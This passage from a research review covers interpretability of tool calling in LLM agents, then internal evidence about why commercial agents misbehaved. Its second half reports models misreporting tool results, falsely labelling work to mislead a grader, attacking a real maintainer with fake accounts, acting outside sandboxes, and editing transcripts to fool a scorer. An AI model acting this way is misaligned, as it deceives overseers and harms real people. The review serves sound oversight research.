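| Without the tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template creates the tendency to call a tool, and the tool description makes the model attend to what the user asked. This default applies only when there is a task, since greetings and unrelated questions led to no calls. It also depends on wording more than it appears to in the table. A coding task with no verb led to a call 32.3% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the same kind of task with a neutral verb. The neutral verbs "handle" and "process" sound like requests to do something, so part of the default may come from them.

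The researchers looked for the suppression inside the model using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict what a layer's block of neurons will add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding an activation. In layers 20 to 23, features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the gap between the two kinds of prompt as features more active on execution prompts. One of the analysis features promotes words such as "nowhere", "none" and "nothing".

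Silencing five of the strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360 features in those layers, raised the tool-call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%. Silencing five randomly chosen suppressing features gave a rate of 2.5%. The five strong features therefore reduce tool calls, but the model still answered about three quarters of the prompts with text, which means many other features must contribute.

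A broader intervention gives stronger evidence about the vector itself. The researchers replaced the outputs of all the neuron blocks in layers 20 to 23 with those from the matching execution prompts, which raised the call rate on analysis prompts to 95.0%. When they then reset the layer-24 activation to its original position along the tool-call vector, keeping all the other changes, the call rate fell to zero. The replaced outputs evidently affect the decision through this one direction.

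The verbs that suppress a tool call depend on which tools the agent has. Qwen3-8B made a call for 4% of requests to "review" when it had the file-writing tool, and for all of them when it had a tool for submitting reviews instead. A label such as "analysis verbs" may therefore describe a feature well for one agent and badly for another with different tools.

### Choosing between tools

An agent with many tools must also decide which one to use. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the last-token activations from two or three requests for each tool. To steer a model from one tool to another, they added the difference between the two tools' averages. With a list of 15 invented tools, this made eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters name the intended tool in 56% to 78% of cases. Adding random vectors worked in at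 most three of 210 cases.

At the last layer, the direction worked no better than forcing the model to start with the first token of the tool's name, so that result doesn't show how the model chooses. In the middle layers of the three models that the researchers examined closely, the direction switched more calls than one that only raised the score of the tool's name. The direction also kept at least 92% of its effect after they removed the part that raises the scores of tool names. Some of the choice is therefore present before the model starts preparing a particular word.

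Wu and colleagues also show how decoding can mislead. They could usually identify the right tool by finding the one whose average activation was closest to a new request's activation. But a separate text encoder given only the request did about as well, so the activation might represent the request's topic rather than the model's choice.

Shuffling the list of tools helped separate the tool a request needs from the tool the model picks, because the new order sometimes changed the model's answer to the same request. In Gemma 3 4B, the decoded tool matched the model's answer under the same order 172 times and its answer under the other order 75 times. In Qwen3-4B, both counts were 76. So for Qwen, the method found which tool the request needed but didn't predict which one the model would pick.

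Steering also became less reliable as the list of tools grew. Its success rate across the three models was 63–75% with 15 tools and 20–25% with 150.

### Needing a tool and calling one

Agents often call tools they don't need, which wastes time and money. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested whether models represent the need for a tool even when their tool calls don't reflect it. Their benchmark covers arithmetic, factual questions and step-by-step procedures. The questions range from easy ones, such as the capital of France, to hard ones about invented entities, which no model could have learned about. They counted a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one.

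The six models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Llama-3.3-70B, made far too many tool calls by default. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted which tasks needed a tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96, but that need was a poor guide to whether the models called one.

Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply. When the probe indicated that a tool was unnecessary, they used "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise they used a sentence saying that a tool was needed. The table compares this method with two instructions in the prompt, averaged over the six models.

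| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and opening sentence | −0.48 | −1.7 |
| "Use tools sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 |
| "Use tools only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 |

The probe cut tool calls by about 38%. Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool worked less well. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model described the tool call without making it.

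The practical result is strong, but "know" may overstate what the probe detects. A classifier could score well by recognising types of question that tend to be hard, such as those with very large numbers. The AUROC stayed above 0.83 within each level of difficulty, so the probe does more than separate easy sets from hard ones, but it might still be recognising kinds of task within a level. The opening sentence also doesn't test causation inside the model, because the model is responding to new text rather than a changed activation.

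### Tool-need and tool-risk probes

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a similar monitor from SAE features. They work at the bank Barclays, where an agent's unnecessary or dangerous action could be expensive, and they wanted warnings that a person could inspect. They used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. At each step of recorded agent runs, they averaged the activations of the last 32 tokens before the action and encoded the result with published SAEs. They trained one probe to predict whether the step needed a tool and another to predict whether the tool call was low, medium or high risk. A step counted as needing a tool if the reference run called one there, whether or not the model would have failed without it.

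The tool-need probe was right on 75.3% of test steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, where about half the steps needed a tool. The tool-risk probe was right on 90.3% of calls for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, but always answering "low" would have been right on 88.8% of the GPT-OSS calls, since 876 of the 987 were low risk. Overall accuracy is therefore less useful than the share of high-risk calls the probe identified, which was 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma.

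In a replay of the recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. As Sun and colleagues also found, the need for a tool was often decodable even when the model didn't act on it. But the probe raised false alarms on 225 of the 966 steps that needed no tool, so it would almost certainly raise at least one in a long run.

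Tatsat and Shater also tested the probes on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark unlike the training data. The tool-need probe was correct on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. They treat this as evidence that the signal transfers. However, the error rates they report for the two models imply that about 88% of the steps needed a tool. A monitor that always predicted "tool needed" would therefore have been about as accurate as the GPT-OSS probe and more accurate than the Gemma probe.

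Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that probes on the raw activations were more accurate than those on SAE features in the main test. They still prefer SAE features because an auditor can look up which ones caused a warning. The top features for tool need have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which would not help an auditor much. The features for risk are easier to understand, and Gemma's include several for passwords and logins. But the researchers assigned the risk levels by keyword and counted authentication as high risk, so the probe may have partly learned that rule.

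Tatsat and Shater also removed the ten most important features for GPT-OSS, which reversed the tool-need probe's prediction on four of ten steps. The model never ran with the features removed, so the experiment measured only their effect on the probe. Tatsat and Shater make this clear, but Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, cite the experiment as testing a causal effect on tool selection.

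### Dependencies between calls

An agent's tool calls often depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might look up a customer, then use the customer's number from the result to find an order. Sun and Kazakov tested whether a model represents these dependencies. They ran Qwen3-32B on 105 shopping-service conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and counted one call as depending on another if its arguments repeated text from the earlier call's output. A probe predicted whether two calls were dependent from the activations at the end of each.

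Its AUROC was 0.869 on 1,129 pairs of calls. Because agents tend to do things in a standard order, a classifier that used only the positions of the calls reached 0.792. One that used positions, tool names and overlapping text reached 0.830, so the activations added a little. They added more for indirect links, where one call feeds another through a third, with an AUROC of 0.986 compared with 0.823 for position alone. The pattern recurred in Llama-3.3-70B. On a benchmark where the model wrote its whole plan at once, the activations added nothing beyond position.

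Sun and Kazakov then tested for causation by taking activations from a run with a different pattern of links and patching them in at the earlier call. The probe's score at the later call shifted slightly, so the patched information had reached the later call, but none of the agent's next calls changed. The links can be decoded, but nobody has shown that the agent uses this representation to choose its actions.

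An investigator can usually find such links in the log. Sun and Kazakov obtained their own labels by matching text, which is simpler than training a probe and is exact for these links. Activations would be more useful for dependencies that leave no repeated text, such as a decision based on a count of earlier results, but the study didn't cover those.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to call tools. To find out what this training changes, researchers can use a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns one dictionary for the activations of two models. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version that had learned tool use through reinforcement learning. Their crosscoders reserved some features for each model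 and shared the rest between them.

They steered the trained model with one of its reserved features:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,f\,w$$

Here $f$ is the feature's current activation and $w$ is its direction. With $\alpha = 32$, the change adds 31 times what the feature was already contributing. On 40 prompts, this raised the share of replies that named an available tool by 65 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 48 to 82.

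The effect is impressively large, but it has less to do with deciding to use a tool than the title implies. The feature is active on formatting, such as the markers around tool calls and responses. A call to any tool on the list counted as a success, whether or not the tool suited the request. In the example that Shportko and colleagues give, the model first replied that the user's request was unclear and asked for details. After steering, it made up a request to split a list of numbers into pairs and called a tool to do it, which counted as a success.

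The result also comes from the best of many combinations of features and steering strengths, and the researchers haven't repeated it on new prompts. Even without steering, replacing the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised its score from 19% to an average of 50.1%, although reconstruction is supposed to change as little as possible. Steering 38 of the shared features together worked almost as well, with a gain of 62.5 points, so tool use was not confined to one feature.

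### Steering compared with prompting

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can be made to call tools at the right times, not just whether it can be made to call them. In the first test, agents had to call a tool, ask the user for missing information or explain that no available tool would work. In the follow-up test, the user or the program supplied what had been missing, and the agent had to make the correct call. A third test used 600 longer conversations in which the agent's tools actually ran.

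The table shows success rates. "Mean difference" is the method used to compute the tool-call vector, although Cai and colleagues estimated their directions from different examples. The last column shows the best result from up to six steering methods.

| Model and test | No steering | Prompting | Mean difference | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, first decision | 32.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 42.0% |
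| Qwen3-8B, follow-up | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, long conversations | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first decision | 25.7% | 41.0% | 25.8% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, follow-up | 2.0% | 20.8% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long conversations | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, first decision | 38.7% | 65.7% | 44.3% | 46.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, follow-up | 20.5% | 45.3% | 25.3% | 26.5% |
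| Gemma-2-9B, long conversations | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Prompting did best in every follow-up test, usually by a wide margin. Steering did slightly better in the long conversations, but every method failed nearly all the time, and the difference on Qwen3-8B (63 successes against 57) could easily be chance. The researchers tested SAE steering only on Gemma, where it gave the best first decisions of any steering method but was almost 20 points behind prompting.

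Gong and colleagues could switch every held-out coding decision in Qwen3-8B. The two results are compatible because a vector can control whether the model opens a call without containing any information about whether a call is appropriate. For a developer who only wants an agent to behave better, a clearer prompt is the sensible first thing to try. The stronger reason to study these directions is that they help explain why an agent calls a tool or doesn't.

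### From small open models to commercial agents

Every model in these experiments has downloadable weights, and most have fewer than 35 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues' method needs only a few hundred pairs of prompts, so other developers could repeat it fairly easily on their own models. Outsiders could repeat only the behavioural half, by swapping verbs and tools and counting the tool calls. They would find it harder to remove the format template, because a commercial service may add its own.

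A reasonable hypothesis to test on a commercial agent is that the scaffold sets a default and the request can suppress it. The suppressing side was stronger in all seven models that Gong and colleagues studied. The details are much less likely to carry over. They intervened at a layer two thirds of the way through Qwen3-8B but almost at the end of Qwen3.5-4B, and the effects on τ²-Bench varied widely.

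Reasoning is a further obstacle. Gong and colleagues switched it off in Qwen3-8B so that the decision would appear in the first token. A commercial agent may reason at length before it calls a tool. The vector at the marker might then reflect only a decision already stated in the reasoning.

Calling a tool is also much simpler to explain than pursuing a plan. In the archive-2 example, the agent would probably have called some tool at step 300 whatever it represented about the folder, either to delete it or to check on the migration. Both calls begin with the same marker, so the tool-call vector can't distinguish them. The directions Wu and colleagues found could separate a deletion tool from a search tool, but their attempts to control an argument's value failed, and the folder's name is an argument. None of these methods would explain why an agent called the right tool and then misreported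 the result, as Claude has done.

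## Can internal evidence show why a commercial agent misbehaved?

When an agent misbehaves, people usually want to know its motive, such as whether it broke a rule to earn a reward or because it thought nobody real would be hurt. Saying that a model had a motive means that it represented that reason when it acted and would have acted differently if it hadn't. A transcript contains the action and any reasons the model wrote down. The activations may contain reasons it left out, but investigators have examined them in only a few published cases of commercial agents misbehaving.

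### The tool that returned 492

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored tool results that were wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one example, in which a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. The system prompt said that users couldn't see tool outputs, for security reasons, but also told the model to report results accurately.

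The NLA's explanations indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that number when it wrote its reply. A reader of the transcript might suspect that the model had planned to hide the tool's answer, but the explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its own answer. A plan to deceive should have appeared earlier, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the mismatch between the two answers at that point.

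They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to the answer. Features for "ends in 91" were active on the problem text, before the tool ran, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the answer, but the "ends in 91" features contributed more.

Two different tools therefore revealed the same early calculation, which makes this the best-supported explanation in this section. The evidence still isn't a full test, because a gradient only estimates the effect of a small change. A more direct test would be to remove the "ends in 91" features and check whether the model then answers 492. Attribution graphs can also change considerably when researchers retrain the SAE with a different random seed.

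The graph explains why the model wrote 491, which was the right answer. The bigger gap is that it doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the disagreement. The line about hidden tool outputs may have encouraged the omission, or the model may just have treated the tool's result as unimportant.

Customers could test part of this explanation without seeing any activations. They could give Opus 4.6 a problem that is too hard to solve without a tool. If the model relies on an answer it has already worked out, it should report the rigged result in this case. They could also delete the line about hidden outputs and see whether the model starts to mention the conflict.

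### A script with a false label

The second case comes from Anthropic's audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a training transcript, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are short names that stand for longer pieces of code. It wrote a script that used a macro anyway, and at the top it set the variable "No_macro_used" to "True".

The transcript alone shows that the model broke the rule and made a false statement about it, but not why it made the statement. The variable is at the top, so the model might have written it intending to comply and then used a macro anyway. According to the NLA's explanations, however, the model was reasoning about a grader and regarded the variable as a way to mislead it. The model wrote none of this down. It is plausible that it would reason about a grader, because models in training usually have one.

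Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6, using a much simpler task. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. This is the task in which changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations led to more odd numbers, while steering with a random vector had less effect.

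That result supports the NLA's account of Opus 4.6's choice. It is much weaker evidence about the macro, because it comes from a different model whose prompt stated the reward outright. The researchers also describe Opus 4.6's behaviour on this prompt as brittle.

A direct test would be to weaken the grader concept in Mythos Preview just before it writes the variable and check whether the variable still appears. Researchers could also check whether the model adds the same variable to scripts without macros. If it does, the false label could come from a habit of documenting its work, which would be careless but not deceptive.

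### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

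Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August, AISI's researchers weren't yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations in October.

AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. The researchers could read the model's full written reasoning, but they relied on replays and direct questions, and none of their main experiments measured the model's activations.

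The researchers summarised the run until just before the attack, as agent programs do when the context fills up. They inserted up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue from the summary with simulated tools. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked about the maintainer.

The added information changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but did not stop it from attacking. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. It continued in three of 25 even when the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". These counts include replays in which the model only prepared an attack.

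As in the archive-2 example, the original summaries repeated an early mistake as an established fact by using words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones in every replay, but the attacks continued, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

They also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep one. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Mythos 5 itself came out in June 2026. Less capable Claude models made fewer bad arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern.

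Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They say that, whatever the evidence, Mythos 5 tended to reach conclusions that let it finish its task acceptably. They think the likely motive was completing the task, but concede that this is hard to analyse.

The replays show a gap between the model's answers and its actions, which has at least two possible explanations. Mythos 5 may have represented the maintainer as real during the attack and gone ahead anyway, or it may have considered whether the maintainer was real only when asked. The size of the gap also depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. Only three showed a clear gap when the question was whether the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning and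 answers both come from the model under investigation, and that it's unclear how to verify either.

Both October investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they reached different conclusions about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. In 100 simulated scenarios that AISI ran several times each, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 suspected an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models suspected one much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that training explains the improvement. Anthropic could test this by steering the newer models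 away from evaluation awareness, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, and seeing whether the attacks return.

### Mythos 5's activations in a different incident

Anthropic had already examined Mythos 5's activations for another attack. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models reached real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The assessment didn't cover the AISI incident, so its measurements aren't evidence of what the model represented while it was attacking the maintainer. But they come from the same model, which kept describing real systems as simulated in both incidents.

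In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based solely on the model's statements.

Tests of the model's behaviour had undermined the July explanation. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs only about 1% of the time.

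Anthropic also replayed the point just before the model committed to its plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model's output described it as possibly real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the model had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned.

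Anthropic then used NLAs and the template lens (T-lens) to look for unspoken doubts in the activations. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word.

| What the tools detected | How often | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| T-lens: words such as "probably" while the model called its environment simulated | 11.6% of tokens | 8.2% in a matched control |
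| NLA: the environment is real, while the model called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| NLA: rationalising, in answers that denied causing harm | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |

Each of these results has a mundane explanation. The T-lens difference is small. In the second row, the environment was real, so an accurate description of the model's input would contain signs of that regardless of what the model had concluded. One NLA explanation mentioned a "real" payment page, which might only mean that the page had loaded properly. Running the same NLA on a test in a simulated environment would show how often it produces such descriptions even when the environment isn't real.

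Anthropic offers an innocent reading of the third row. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so an explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" might only describe that text. Anthropic thinks the internal evidence is inconclusive on its own but weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

The assessment includes a better comparison for an unreleased research model that had broken into other companies' systems. When asked what it would do if it knew its target was real, the model answered 225 out of 300 times that it wouldn't proceed. It continued its task anyway in 210 of those 225 cases, and the NLA detected rationalising in ten of the 210. The NLA found no reliable sign of rationalising in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

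This helps, but how much depends on the number of such answers. If they were just the remaining 15 of the 225, a true rate of 5% would produce no detections about half the time. Anthropic would need about 60 such answers to have a 95% chance of at least one detection.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had less evidence. About 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR and Redwood Research in August. They concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing answer keys.

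This conclusion is based on text. According to Henry, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. Henry searched METR's report and OpenAI's own for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query it either.

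Some of the transcript text was unreliable. Henry quotes METR's finding that the agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. METR found successful small-scale alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out better ones it had missed.

The alterations are evidence that the agents cared about scoring, which supports METR's conclusion. But they also mean that the agents may have written some of their reasoning for the imagined scorer, which would make it a poor record of why they acted. The investigators couldn't settle this by replaying the decisions, as AISI did with Mythos 5, because replays require access to the model. They couldn't, for instance, test whether an agent would still join the attack after being told that no scorer would read its transcript.

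We also can't tell from the transcripts whether agents that gave the same reason had the same motive. One might have been trying to learn how the scoring worked, while another copied an explanation from the message board, and both would have written similar reasoning. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to change what each agent reads or examine its internal representations before it reads the board.

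OpenAI could still restore the model and recompute the activations if it has kept the weights and the exact input to every call, but those questions will probably go unanswered if it has kept only the transcripts.

### From an active concept to a motive

Suppose an investigator does get the activations and finds that a concept such as deception was active when an agent misbehaved. How far this supports a motive depends on how often the concept would be active without that motive. If $M$ means that the agent had the motive and $C$ that the concept was active, Bayes' rule gives

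$$\frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(\text{not } M \mid C)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(C \mid \text{not } M)}$$

Suppose one in ten misreported tool results involves an intention to mislead, so the odds of intent start at 1 to 9. Suppose also that a deception concept is active in 90% of those cases, and in 30% of cases where the model has merely detected an error. Finding the concept active triples the odds to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, so an honest mistake would still be the more likely explanation.

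Nobody knows the true percentages for Opus 4.6. To measure them, researchers would need many runs in which they already knew the motive, but they have no ground truth for a commercial model's beliefs or goals. They can train a model to have a known motive, as Anthropic did for its auditing games, and count how often their tools detect it. But a deliberately trained motive may be easier or harder to detect than one that arose by accident.

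Some concepts are so common that finding them in a run that went wrong explains little. Mythos Preview internally represented the possibility that it might be in a test, without saying so, in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An investigator who found this concept in a run that went wrong would have to show that it was more common in such runs than in others.

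Several concepts can also be active at once, and each may suggest a different motive. In the odd-number task, the NLA's explanations indicated that Opus 4.6 represented a reward for even numbers, a possible alignment test, and both odd and even candidate answers. A reader could have attributed the model's behavior to the reward or to the suspected test. Steering the reward concept affected the answer, which supported the first interpretation but didn't rule out that the suspected test also had an effect.

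A model may also represent a fact about its action that isn't its reason for acting. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that its reckless actions are "transgressive" while it takes them. Even if this is right, the model may not be taking them because they are transgressive. It might represent that it is breaking a rule but act only to finish the task, as a driver who is late for work may knowingly speed just to arrive on time.

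NLAs carry an additional risk because they can produce a whole story, including who is deceiving whom, with parts of it made up. The risk is especially high for the macro explanation because the suspicious variable name already suggests deception.

### When developers investigate their own models

Developers also have an interest in finding some motives rather than others. Anthropic's July explanation, that Claude had mistaken real targets for simulated ones, made the incidents look more like operational failures than a fault in the model. Its September assessment was much harsher, and Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could examine it. Both steps make it less likely that Anthropic deliberately downplayed the incidents, but its first explanation was still the more convenient one.

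AISI also had an interest in the outcome. It had run a test in which a model could reach the internet, and a finding of misalignment could shift attention from its own precautions, although AISI wrote in its report that such environments also need better security. The two October investigations were not fully independent, because the teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked. Their agreement about Mythos 5 is still some evidence, since AISI based its conclusions on its own replays.

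Some questions are very hard to answer without the developer's help. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reached convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training records. Anthropic, which did have access, reports in its September assessment that it found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but that the rate didn't rise as training went on. This counts against the simplest version of the AISI researchers' hypothesis. Anthropic didn't find a definitive cause.

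### Replication, interventions and outside access

Replication can show whether an explanation of one run describes the model's usual behaviour. Anthropic's research model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the company name was fictitious, so evidence that the company was real did affect its behaviour. But the original run was unusual, and an explanation based on it alone would have suggested that the model avoided harm once it knew a target was real, making it seem much safer than it was.

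Intervening on a model's activations could distinguish between explanations that replays can't. In AISI's incident, an investigator could find a direction that distinguishes real people from simulated ones, then push the model's activations towards "real" just before it acts. If Mythos 5 attacked because it represented the maintainer as simulated, the attacks should become rarer. If it already represented the maintainer as real, the push should make little difference, and directions for harm or for the limits of the task would be better candidates to test next.

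If steering the agent changed nothing, the result would be hard to interpret, because the investigator might have chosen the wrong direction, layer or strength. Before steering the agent, the investigator should check that the direction changes the model's answers to simple questions about who is real. The test would also need random directions as a control.

In the case of the rigged tool, interventions could test why Opus 4.6 didn't mention the tool's result, as well as why it gave the number it did. An investigator could suppress the deception signal as the model answers and see whether it starts to mention the result. If it still doesn't, the signal probably just registered the discrepancy without causing the omission.

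Outside investigators could choose which of these tests to run and publish any that fail. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents in the September assessment over an initial eight weeks. Its wide-ranging access includes transcripts and employees who may share confidential information. METR can use the transcripts to check Anthropic's reading of what the models wrote. To check the claim that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts, it would also need to run the NLA on transcripts it chooses itself, including some from environments that really were simulated.
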